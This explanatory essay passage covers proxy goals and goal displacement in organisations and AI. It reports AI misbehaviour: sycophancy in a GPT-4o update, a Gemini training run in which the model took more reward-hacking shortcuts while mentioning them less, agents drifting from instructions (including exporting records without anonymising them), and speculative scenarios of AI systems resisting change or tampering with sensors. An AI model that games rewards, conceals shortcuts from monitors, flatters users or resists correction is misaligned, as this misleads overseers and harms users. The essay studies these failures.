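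Several of the checks deal with the faults described above. If the agent chooses a different function name from the human solution, a language model can adapt the tests to it, which would avoid the trouble with `get_annotation`. The agent's own tests must fail on the original, broken code, because a test that passes with or without the fix is useless. Task writers also try to cheat each task with a wrong solution, and they write an unusual correct solution to check that it passes. Lu and colleagues report a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, so far fewer wrong solutions pass.

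In one of their examples, the task is to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the other lines directly to the error stream, where `LOG_WARNING` also prints. Ordinary tests miss this because the user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest to the screen.

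The patch fails because a maintainer made this a blocking criterion. No one gamed anything, and the patch would correctly pass a test of the program's current output. The subgoal was too narrow because the maintainer wanted code that would survive later changes. FrontierCode relies on the maintainer to foresee such problems and doesn't check whether they occur when the code later changes.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) increased the number of blocking criteria by 43% and made the tasks larger. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. Suppose a user reports a bug in one part of the code, and the same bug exists in a similar part nearby. An agent that fixes only the reported bug has done what the user literally asked, but a good programmer would have fixed both.

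| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

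Less than 11 points separate these eight models on the older version, compared with almost 28 on the newer, harder one, where SWE-2 drops from third place to sixth. Stricter criteria can't fully explain the difference, because the reference solutions in version 2.0 also change 89% more lines of code on average. The score drops also don't show whether models have improved, since they compare the same models on different tasks.

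Even a maintainer's decision to merge is only a local test. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the patch that the project merged, and Cognition's checks often found mistakes in unusual cases. In one project, an AI agent found a security hole in code that maintainers had already accepted. In METR's experiment, maintainers also rejected nearly a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had once merged.

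### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 a much more visible failure reached the users of ChatGPT. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, then the default model, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's own account of how this got through. The parent goal was a model that served its users well, and OpenAI had several local tests for it:

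- In offline evaluations, the model answers fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths and coding, and some sets test its behaviour. The results generally looked good.
- In A/B tests, a small number of users try the new version, and OpenAI compares their ratings and how they use it. They seemed to like it.
- Safety evaluations mostly look for help the model might give to malicious users. They also cover its answers on topics such as suicide and health.
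- Experienced staff talk to the model before launch to get a feel for it. Some of them reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the tests that could block a launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. The staff who tested GPT-4o by hand didn't name it as a problem either, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Yet OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it.

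OpenAI launched a ChatGPT update that had good numbers, even though a few testers had a vague sense that something was wrong. The company later described this decision as "the wrong call". The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions uncritical praise for almost any idea and even support for delusions.

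OpenAI could see by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback and memory, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In that case, the subgoals interfered with one another in a way that testing them one at a time couldn't reveal. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no figures, so it's unclear how much each change contributed.

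The ratings were also a weak test of the parent goal, even though neither the users who gave them nor the staff who counted them were gaming anything. In its first statement, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer when they read it. If the answer encouraged them to quit their job on impulse, they may feel differently a month later, but the rating stays the same.

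Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics are good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy and planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. The sycophancy tests should catch the same fault next time, but they won't necessarily catch a new one, such as the harmless fondness for goblins that a small reward signal later gave OpenAI's models. The promise to take testers' impressions more seriously may be more valuable than any single new test, although impressions are hard to weigh and testers will sometimes be wrong.

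### Penalising talk of shortcuts

Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, such as reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task. A plan to take the shortcut may appear in that reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

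The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any model Google released. The parent goal was a model that takes fewer shortcuts. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen a big improvement.

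But the signs of hacking in the model's actual solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. If shortcuts increased at the same rate as the signs of hacking, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

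Google also examined a comparable run in which the process that assigned the penalty had no access to the model's reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the silence, though the runs compared were small.

Taking the shortcuts was gaming, but the model's silence about them doesn't prove that it meant to hide anything. If training penalises a shortcut mainly when the model mentions it, training will favour runs in which the model takes the shortcut without mentioning it. Like the census in Campbell's Chicago example, a model's reasoning is easier to trust if no reward or penalty depends on what it contains. Google gives the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

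## How a subgoal comes to be pursued for its own sake

In most of the failures described so far, someone still cared about the parent goal but relied on a poor test of it or on too many fallible steps. In goal displacement, people forget the parent goal or stop caring about it, but keep pursuing the subgoal.

Suppose an office loses money to a forged invoice and starts requiring two signatures on every payment. At first, everyone knows why. Auditors begin to check for the signatures, and clerks who always collect them do well in their annual reviews. New clerks learn about the signatures from a checklist that doesn't mention the forgery. Some years later, the office buys software that checks every invoice. The signatures no longer prevent anything, but clerks still hold up urgent payments to get them, even though nobody decided that signatures mattered more than paying on time.

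### Rules, departments and measurable goals

The sociologist Robert Merton described this process in a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957). A large office works only if its staff behave predictably, so it encourages strong devotion to the rules. Merton thinks this devotion is often stronger than the work requires, much as an engineer makes the supports of a bridge stronger than necessary. Officials then transfer their loyalty from the aims of the organisation to the details of the rules, and "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". *Social Structure and Anomie*, published two years earlier, describes the extreme case, a group that has forgotten its original purposes and keeps to the prescribed conduct almost obsessively.

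Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen wanted to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau ruled that he had interrupted his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had gone with an American expedition on a ship flying the American flag. The example is less clear-cut than Merton suggests, because the bureau had a reason for its ruling. It explained that treating Byrd's base as American soil would mean taking a position on an international question, which wasn't its job. But that reason had little to do with whether Balchen would make a good citizen.

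Self-interest explains some of this attachment to rules. Promotion by seniority and a guaranteed pension reward people who conform, and colleagues who expect to spend their careers together tend to defend one another. But Merton thinks pride in the work may matter more. He notes that even pickpockets enjoy mastering the difficult and prestigious feat of picking a left front trouser pocket, despite the added risk.

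Philip Selznick examined delegation in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). Leaders hand parts of the work to departments, whose staff get better at it but also gain an interest in their department's budget, reputation and survival, and begin to decide questions by what suits the department. Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, an agency that Congress created in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor region. The agency ran its farm programme through local agricultural colleges, and its own agricultural staff ended up defending the colleges' interests against other government programmes.

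In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon explain why units within an organization attend to goals they can measure. They call a goal operational if people can tell whether an action helps to achieve it. "Vaccinate 5,000 children by June" is operational, while "improve public health" hardly is. A unit responsible for improving public health therefore needs a subgoal like the vaccination target to guide its daily work. Its members then spend their time on that subgoal, talk mostly to colleagues who share it and receive mostly information relevant to it. Other considerations rarely come up, even if nobody is selfish or especially fond of rules.

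Organisations may well gain more than they lose from rules and specialised departments. Merton considers efficiency the chief merit of bureaucracy, and argues only that what makes it efficient in general makes it inefficient in particular cases. If a fixed procedure saves ten minutes on each of 1,000 ordinary applications and adds ten hours to each of five unusual ones, the office saves about 117 hours overall. But all of the extra delay falls on five applicants, and staff who have stopped asking what the procedure is for may not notice if the number of unusual cases rises to fifty, even though 17 would be enough to wipe out the saving. Merton, Selznick, and March and Simon rely mostly on case studies and general reasoning, so it's unclear how often organisations end up worse off.

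### Mistaking the measure for the goal

It's hard to tell from a case study whether people have lost sight of a goal or are just doing what they're paid for. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) studied this question experimentally in *Lost in Translation*. They use the term "surrogation" for managers' tendency to act as though a measure were the strategy it stands for. For example, a manager whose job is to keep customers satisfied may start to treat customer survey scores as satisfaction itself.

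Choi and colleagues ran two experiments that compared pay based on a single measure of a strategy with pay based on several. Participants treated the measure as if it were the strategy, which is called surrogation, and did so most when their pay depended on a single measure. Money doesn't fully explain this, because surrogation persisted without an incentive, and even when participants had to give up money to maximise the measure.

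Choi and colleagues explain this with attribute substitution, a psychological theory that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. Asked whether customers are satisfied, for example, a manager might answer with the survey score. When there are several measures, no single number is such a convenient substitute. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* reports that brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to phrases about measures than to phrases about strategies. This fits the idea that measures are easier to think about, but it doesn't by itself show that people confuse measures with strategies.

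In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) ran a smaller experiment with 80 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They made decisions as managers of a company that valued either stability and accountability or flexibility and invention. Some received fixed pay and others received performance pay. Here too, performance pay increased surrogation, but the company's culture made no significant difference. With only about 20 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of culture.

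Pay may work partly by changing people's behaviour first and their beliefs afterwards. Jeremiah Bentley found in 2019 that people paid on a measure distorted their decisions to suit it, and then came to believe more strongly that the measure drove the outcome. The belief may have spared them the discomfort of acting against their own judgement. Bentley found less surrogation when people could explain their decisions in writing. Paul Black and colleagues later found that managers may surrogate on a measure even without being paid on it, just because someone shows it to them.

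These experiments partly test the claim in Yudkowsky's *Lost Purposes* that people rarely lose track of plans they devised themselves. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, a follow-up by Choi, Hecht and Tayler, found that managers who helped select a strategy surrogated less. Joining the discussion without making the choice didn't have the same effect. Yudkowsky therefore seems right that people keep better track of the purpose of a plan they chose.

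Having a choice reduced surrogation but didn't eliminate it. The experiments also show that one person working with a single number can lose sight of its purpose, even without a long chain of committees, publishers and teachers. They can't show how well people remember the purpose of their own plans over several years, since the participants worked on short, artificial tasks.

### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes longer-term cases in *Value Capture*. A relative of Nguyen's went on a European holiday with two old friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily target. Nguyen has also heard many people say that they put on a Fitbit to become healthier or happier, and realised years later that they had forgotten that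 larger goal. These people chose both the goal and the device, so their stories count against Yudkowsky's claim, though they are only anecdotes.

In Nguyen's account, value capture begins with a person or group whose values are rich, subtle or not yet fully formed. An institution or device then offers a simpler, explicit version of those values, often a number. The simpler version comes to dominate their decisions, and they never adapt it to their own situation. Unlike surrogation, this needn't involve a mistake about what the number measures. People can know that steps aren't the same as health and still plan their day around their step count, and some buy a step counter because they want that motivation.

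Nguyen's main example is the *US News & World Report* ranking of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the rankings, schools had different missions, such as academic research, corporate law or helping the local community, and applicants had to think about which mission suited them. After the rankings began, most schools gave up their missions and worked on what the ranking formula counts, such as the grades and test scores of new students.

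The administrators may have kept their old values and pursued rank because a lower one meant fewer donations and applicants. Nguyen regards their behaviour as a response to bad incentives. But most applicants seemed to care about the rank itself and assumed they should attend the "best" school that would take them. The evidence about applicants is weaker. Espeland and Sauder relied on online discussions among them, and employers care about the rankings too, so it's hard to tell whether applicants valued rank for itself or were planning their careers sensibly.

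The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, is a clearer case because no rewards were attached to it. Its committee warned in a long report that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments mostly ignored the report and became very keen to move up the list.

People don't always change how they describe their values. An academic may sincerely say they care about truth and understanding, but judge each of their papers by its citation count. Nguyen calls this application capture. Asking people what their goals are therefore won't necessarily reveal that anything has changed.

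Nguyen thinks using a proxy is fine as long as the person remains in charge of it. Someone might aim for a daily number of steps for a few months, then ask whether they feel better and move more easily. If they don't, they can drop the target or add another. Nguyen also doesn't claim that value capture is always wrong. Ready-made values save effort, and other people understand them immediately, but institutions design them to be easy to count and compare, not to suit one person's life. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, trying to move up the standard difficulty scale led to exhaustion and dread. Nguyen came to enjoy the sport by looking for elegant climbs instead.

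### Goals that only went along with success

A machine-learning system can acquire the wrong goal during training without ever having had the right one. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns a reward, and several goals may lead to the same reward in every situation that comes up. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019), which analyses this problem, gives the hypothetical example of a cleaning robot whose learned goal is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. This produces clean floors in training, but if the robot later finds a way to scatter the dust again, it will do so in order to sweep more.

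In an early demonstration, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

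The agent was still competent. Langosco and colleagues count runs in which it missed the coin but reached the end separately from runs in which it died or got stuck. The reward was also correct, since the agent got it only for collecting the coin. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation. It differs from overoptimisation of a reward model because it can happen even with a perfect measure of success. When two goals always coincide in training, the agent gets the same reward for pursuing either one.

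A success rate alone can hide the problem. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels still got the coin in 59.13% of levels after the coin was moved to random places. That is weak evidence that it was trying to get the coin, since a baseline agent managed 55.50%. The trained agent also ran straight past coins that weren't in its way, and it may have done slightly better than the baseline only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

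Varying the coin's position in training fixes this fault. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere in the level. The fix was easy because the researchers knew which two goals the agent might confuse. Developers who train a system for a large, open-ended task don't know in advance which goals it might confuse.

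### Goal drift in language-model agents

Language-model agents usually receive their goals as written instructions, so researchers can test directly whether the agents keep to them. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original goal over time. They put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Some agents had to maximise profit under pressure from emails and news articles to cut carbon emissions, and others had these goals reversed. None of the messages contained a direct instruction to change goals. Each run lasted 30 steps, each representing three months of trading.

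The drift score measures how much the share of the available budget invested in stocks matching the assigned goal falls under pressure. If an agent invests 80% of its budget in such stocks without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2, out of a maximum of 1. When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37.

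Drift almost disappeared when the instructions added that the assigned goal was the agent's only goal and that it should completely ignore the other one. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from how the agent interpreted its instructions. A human fund manager told to maximise profit might also think the instruction had limits after reading that the fund's investments were poisoning groundwater.

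Another test by Arike and colleagues is closer to goal displacement. The agent's real goal was to minimise emissions, but it first had to maximise profit as a temporary means, for example until the fund reached a certain size. It then had 10 steps to return to its real goal. In this test the agent drifted despite emphatic instructions, and it drifted more when the temporary phase was longer.

GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes failed to sell all its old profit stocks, but its new investments never drifted in 240 runs, even when the temporary phase lasted 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. All the models were worse at selling what they had bought for the temporary goal than at choosing the right new stocks, so the old holdings, like the two signatures, tended to stay after the reason for them had gone.

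Arike and colleagues tested several explanations. Distance from the instructions doesn't seem to explain the drift alone, because most drift scores fell sharply when they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length. When they instead replaced the agent's own earlier messages and actions with random text, drift increased with the number of such examples. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, but most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

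Newer models do much better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gave agents the profit goal and the same kind of pressure for 30 steps. Apart from minor fluctuations, every model except GPT-4o mini scored zero for drift. But some newer models inherited drift from GPT-4o mini. When Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash took over a fund it had already steered away from the profit goal, they generally drifted further over the next 10 steps. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. The models that failed were in a similar position to the new clerks, who learn what to do from their predecessors' actions, except that the models still had the original instructions.

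Menon and colleagues also had newer models take over after GPT-4o mini spent 32 steps on a temporary goal of cutting emissions and 10 more in the profit phase that followed. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a drift score of zero within 10 steps. Most others recognised the right goal and invested new money correctly, but kept the old environmental stocks. In a related test, leaving out an explicit reminder that existing holdings counted as part of the budget was enough to make GPT-5 mini fall short. Some of the measured drift may therefore be confusion about the instructions.

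Inherited drift also depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agents had to treat insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pressured them to treat the sickest first. After taking over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Low drift here means only that the agent followed its instructions, and many people would prefer an agent that drifted toward treating the sickest first.

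An agent may also abandon an instruction because it conflicts with a value it learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 12 programming tasks in a row and a standing instruction, such as to prioritise speed over a security check. They added code comments arguing for the opposite. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking the speed instruction in every run. It drifted little when the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

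Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes drifted the other way on privacy, exporting people's records without anonymizing them, against its instructions. Saebo and colleagues used small programs and somewhat contrived choices, and their results are not quite goal displacement, because security was never a means to speed. But the results show that an agent can follow an instruction on the first task and ignore it by the ninth, so checking it only early on isn't enough.

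A subgoal can take over during ordinary work, without anyone pressuring the agent. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to identify an actress and then find out something else about her. Its first search, about a film, identified her, but it made three more searches about that film instead of moving on. In a team of agents, a checker kept rejecting answers that were already good enough, which can turn a success into a failure. The checker would have had a reason to stop if it had considered what the answers were for. Wentworth and Lorell hope subgoals can provide this kind of protection.

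Shen and colleagues trained a second model to watch a single agent at work and redirect it when it seemed to be drifting. The second model stepped in less than once per task on average, and the agent's scores on seven sets of questions rose by an average of 6.66 points. Drift had probably been causing some of the agent's wrong answers, though advice from a second model can help for other reasons too. Recognising drift wasn't easy, and without that training the second model raised the average by only 1.84 points and worsened the results of a team of five agents it supervised.

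## Why long-run consequences are hard to test

A subgoal can also fail when everyone remembers the parent goal, because the consequences come too late to check. For example, a school authority might try a new way of teaching six-year-olds to read, hoping they will earn more as adults. It can measure their reading after a year, but it has to wait 30 years to measure their earnings at 36.

A researcher who starts a 30-year trial on earnings at age 30 will be 60 when the results come in, so a career has room for one or two. In the same 30 years, a colleague who tests against reading scores can run 30 trials, starting each one from the best method so far. If every trial finds a 2% improvement, reading scores end up 81% higher. An earnings trial can compare many methods at once, which helps researchers choose the best of them, but they can't use the results to design new methods until the 30 years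 are over. Most of the progress will therefore be in reading scores, whether or not it leads to higher earnings.

### Small effects and missing people

Long trials usually have to be large as well. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gives a rule of thumb for comparing two groups:

n = 16s²/d²

Here n is the number of people in each group, d is the difference the researchers want to detect, and s² is the variance, a measure of how much people differ anyway. With groups of this size, a real difference of d has an 80% chance of being statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* derives the 16 by rounding up 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

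Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as big takes four times as many people. If the new method raises reading scores by 0.2 standard deviations, detecting that takes 400 pupils per group. Suppose that reading and later earnings correlate at 0.3, and that the method affects earnings only by improving reading. Even if the whole correlation is causal, the effect on earnings is 0.06 standard deviations, and detecting it takes about 4,400 pupils per group. Detecting a rare harm can take even more people. If a practice raises the risk from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the rule gives about 24,000 people per group.

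People also drop out of long studies. If a study loses 3% of its remaining participants every year, only 40% are left after 30 years, so the school authority would have to start with about 11,000 pupils per group. Starting with more pupils doesn't help if those who leave differ from those who stay. For example, if pupils who read well tend to move away for better jobs and researchers lose track of them, the method will look less useful than it was.

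Other effects fall on people nobody is studying, or reach the comparison group and distort the result. Suppose 200 pupils compete for 100 university places, and half of the pupils learnt with the new method. Each half would have won 50 places without the method, but the pupils who used it win 60 and the others win 40. Researchers who compare the two groups will find an advantage of 20 places, although the same number of pupils go to university.

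### Answers that come after the decision

Even an accurate answer is partly out of date when it arrives. Children who learnt to read in 1996 grew up mostly without smartphones and looked for work in a different economy from the one today's six-year-olds will enter. The trial's data can't show how much of the result still applies, so someone has to judge that.

Schools also decide what to teach without waiting 30 years to see the results. David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't know what it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes this as a tension between knowing about a risk and being able to control it, which takes legal authority and political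 support as well as technical skill.

After 30 years, publishers may sell only books for the new reading method, and few teachers may remember the old one. Every school may also have switched, leaving no pupils for comparison. Collingridge's dilemma has become a standard reference, although *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) finds that writers on responsible innovation cite it more often than they engage closely with Collingridge's work. The dilemma describes a tendency rather than a law, and late changes are difficult but possible. Countries removed lead from petrol, for example, after decades of use.

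### Reweighting old records

It's tempting to avoid the wait by using records that already exist. A hospital may have decades of data on treatment decisions and their results, and want to know how patients would have done under a new policy. The simplest approach is to find patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy and give them more weight. In importance sampling, the standard version of this, each record gets a weight equal to the product, over all its steps, of

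(probability of the action under the new policy) / (probability under the old policy)

This gives the right answer on average, but the average can be useless in practice. Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, show why with a simple example. There are two actions at each of H steps. The old policy chose between them by tossing a coin, while the new one always takes the first. The reward is 1 for taking the first action every time and 0 otherwise, so the new policy is worth 1.

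Only one old record in 2^H matches the new policy from start to finish. That record gets a weight of 2^H and the others get zero. With n records, the variance of the estimate is (2^H − 1)/n.

| Steps | Share of records that match | Records needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 3,100 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 102,300 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.05 million | 105 million |
| 30 | 1 in 1.07 billion | 107 billion |

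With 1,000 records of 20 steps, the estimate will be 0 about 99.9% of the time. If one record matches, the estimate will be about 1,049. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights, which prevents such high values, but Guo and colleagues prove that the number of records it needs can still grow in proportion to 2^H.

The same problem arises when the policies are more similar. If the old policy chose each of two actions half the time and the new one chooses them 60% and 40% of the time, the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 per step. After 100 steps the average is about 50, so 5,000 old records are about as informative as 100 new ones. After 365 daily decisions it's about 1.6 million. And if the old policy never took some action, reweighting the records can't show what that action would have done.

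In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) examined newer methods meant to reduce the variance and found, to their surprise, that these don't always do so. They worked out conditions under which the methods do help, in some cases turning exponential growth into polynomial growth. In their review *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) explain that when the number of possible situations is large, no method can avoid exponential growth without further assumptions.

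One such assumption is that there are few possible states and each includes everything relevant to what happens next. Analysts can then reweight by how often each state occurs instead of by whole histories, and the squared error grows only with H². But a patient's chart rarely contains everything that matters later. The H² is also multiplied by factors that measure how much more often the new policy reaches a state or takes an action than the old one did. In the coin-tossing example, the old policy reaches the last good state only once in 2^(H−1) runs, so one of those factors grows exponentially with H.

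Guo and colleagues propose a more practical approach: comparing policies made of longer blocks of actions. If both policies use the same blocks of at least J steps and differ only in when they choose them, the worst-case variance falls from the order of 2^H to 2^(H/J). With 30 steps in blocks of three, it falls from about a billion to about a thousand. If the new policy changes just one three-step block, only those three steps count toward the variance. In a simulated taxi with unreliable information about its position, using blocks of actions reduced the error by about a factor of ten.

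Some subgoals are also good places to split a long record in two. Picking up the passenger is one such subgoal, because the taxi is then equally likely to be at any of the four pick-up points, however well or badly it drove there. Analysts can therefore evaluate the drive to the passenger and the drive to the destination separately and add the results. This works only if how the subgoal is reached doesn't affect the state in which the next stage starts. For example, a courier who wrecks the car on the way to the shop still reaches the subgoal, but starts the trip home with a wrecked car.

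### What trial and error can reach

Goals that people can measure quickly have an advantage, because slow outcomes allow so few trials. Christiano argues in *What failure looks like* (2019) that machine learning will widen this advantage. To get Bob to vote for Alice, a campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work. When the aim is to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, no quick result shows whether the advice was good, so the adviser has to understand why it would lead to a good outcome. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between making someone feel less uncertain and increasing their knowledge.

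Machine learning can search through a huge number of strategies for whatever scores well, so it helps most with goals that can be measured. Christiano expects companies and governments that pursue such goals to do better than others and control a growing share of resources. People will notice some of the failures and improve the proxies. But as the world becomes more complicated, they will need automated systems for that too, and those systems will also pursue something measurable. Most people may get richer in the meantime, so there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

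Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thinks this is an exceptional claim with very little evidence. He points out that Google mostly optimizes its search engine for easily measured goals, and it still gives people much better access to information than before. He adds that large companies and public institutions have a lot of slack, and that governments already regulate them to prevent much smaller risks. Ngo also doubts that the systems in the story make sense. An AI that could get away with extortion for months, or hide police failures from every survey, would need general reasoning about as good as a person's. Developers could probably teach such an AI vaguer goals, just as people can follow vague instructions.

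Christiano replied that the argument was never limited to narrow systems and doesn't deny the benefits. The argument concerns who steers the future in the long run, and people's share of that influence can shrink while their wealth grows. The two also disagree about how much slow checks can achieve. Ngo argues that developers can train a system only on feedback that is fairly quick and easy to collect, but can judge it afterwards using evidence that takes much more time and effort, such as years of work by whole academic disciplines. Trial and error over years is so slow, he argues, that it would do little to produce systems that fool people who use this later evidence.

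Christiano expects a smaller gap between the two kinds of feedback. Collecting 10,000 past examples of one-year plans seems realistic, for instance, and developers will look for training methods that do well on the best check they have. Christiano also imagines a favourable case in which people judge a system's work after a week for training and after a year for deployment, but ultimately care about how it looks after a century. Even then, Christiano sees a significant chance that the system will do well for a year but not indefinitely.

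Ngo rightly points out that delay leaves few chances to learn how to serve a distant goal, but also few to learn how to cheat a distant test. A slow check can therefore be quite trustworthy, although its result may come after the practice is entrenched.

In *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a forum user called grue_slinky argues that people usually find the limits of a new method quickly and without much harm. The post's example is George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to solve a large class of optimisation problems, in the late 1940s. He used it to plan his diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he took vinegar off the list of foods, the next included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he went back to a common-sense diet. The user also reports no sign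 of Christiano's scenario by the end of the 2010s, and asks why measurability should matter more than other limits of machine learning, such as its need for large amounts of data.

Commenters replied that Dantzig could ignore a bad recommendation, while newer systems often act on their own, and that there is no precedent for an economy run mostly by AI. Dantzig could also see that the vinegar was a mistake before he followed the diet. A diet that looked sensible but caused heart disease 30 years later would be a much closer comparison. Like the vinegar, the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update was too obvious to go unnoticed for long.

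In the comments on the original post, Christiano's median expectation is that people will solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they fail, Christiano thinks they will probably still have prevented the most blatant failures for a while, such as AI systems that tamper with their own sensors. Carl Shulman, another commenter, doubts that such a halfway state would last. Shulman argues that people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to build better AI and to undo things like manipulative social media. If they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly all control.

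Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, looks at what might stop people from reversing course:

- Competition could punish anyone who stops first. A police chief who gives up biased prediction software may see reported crime go up and lose the job.
- People who profit from the systems could lobby against new rules.
- It may be genuinely unclear whether the systems do more harm than good, especially while every simple measure is improving.
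- Society could come to depend on them.
- The systems themselves might resist being changed.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for a newsletter, considers dependence and resistance the most important. He also questions the police example, because officers without the software are biased too. Clarke accepts that a flawed algorithm can sometimes be the better choice. Most of this list would apply to any entrenched technology, and only the last item depends on AI systems having aims of their own. The arithmetic of trials gives good support to the claim that trial and error favours quick measures, but the further claim that this leads to a permanent loss of control is much more speculative.

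### Good behaviour as evidence

A record of good behaviour can't prove a system safe, however long it is. In their post for MIRI, Demski and Garrabrant explain why with the example of a program that must only ever print 1. Printing 0 would be a catastrophe, and nobody can understand the code.

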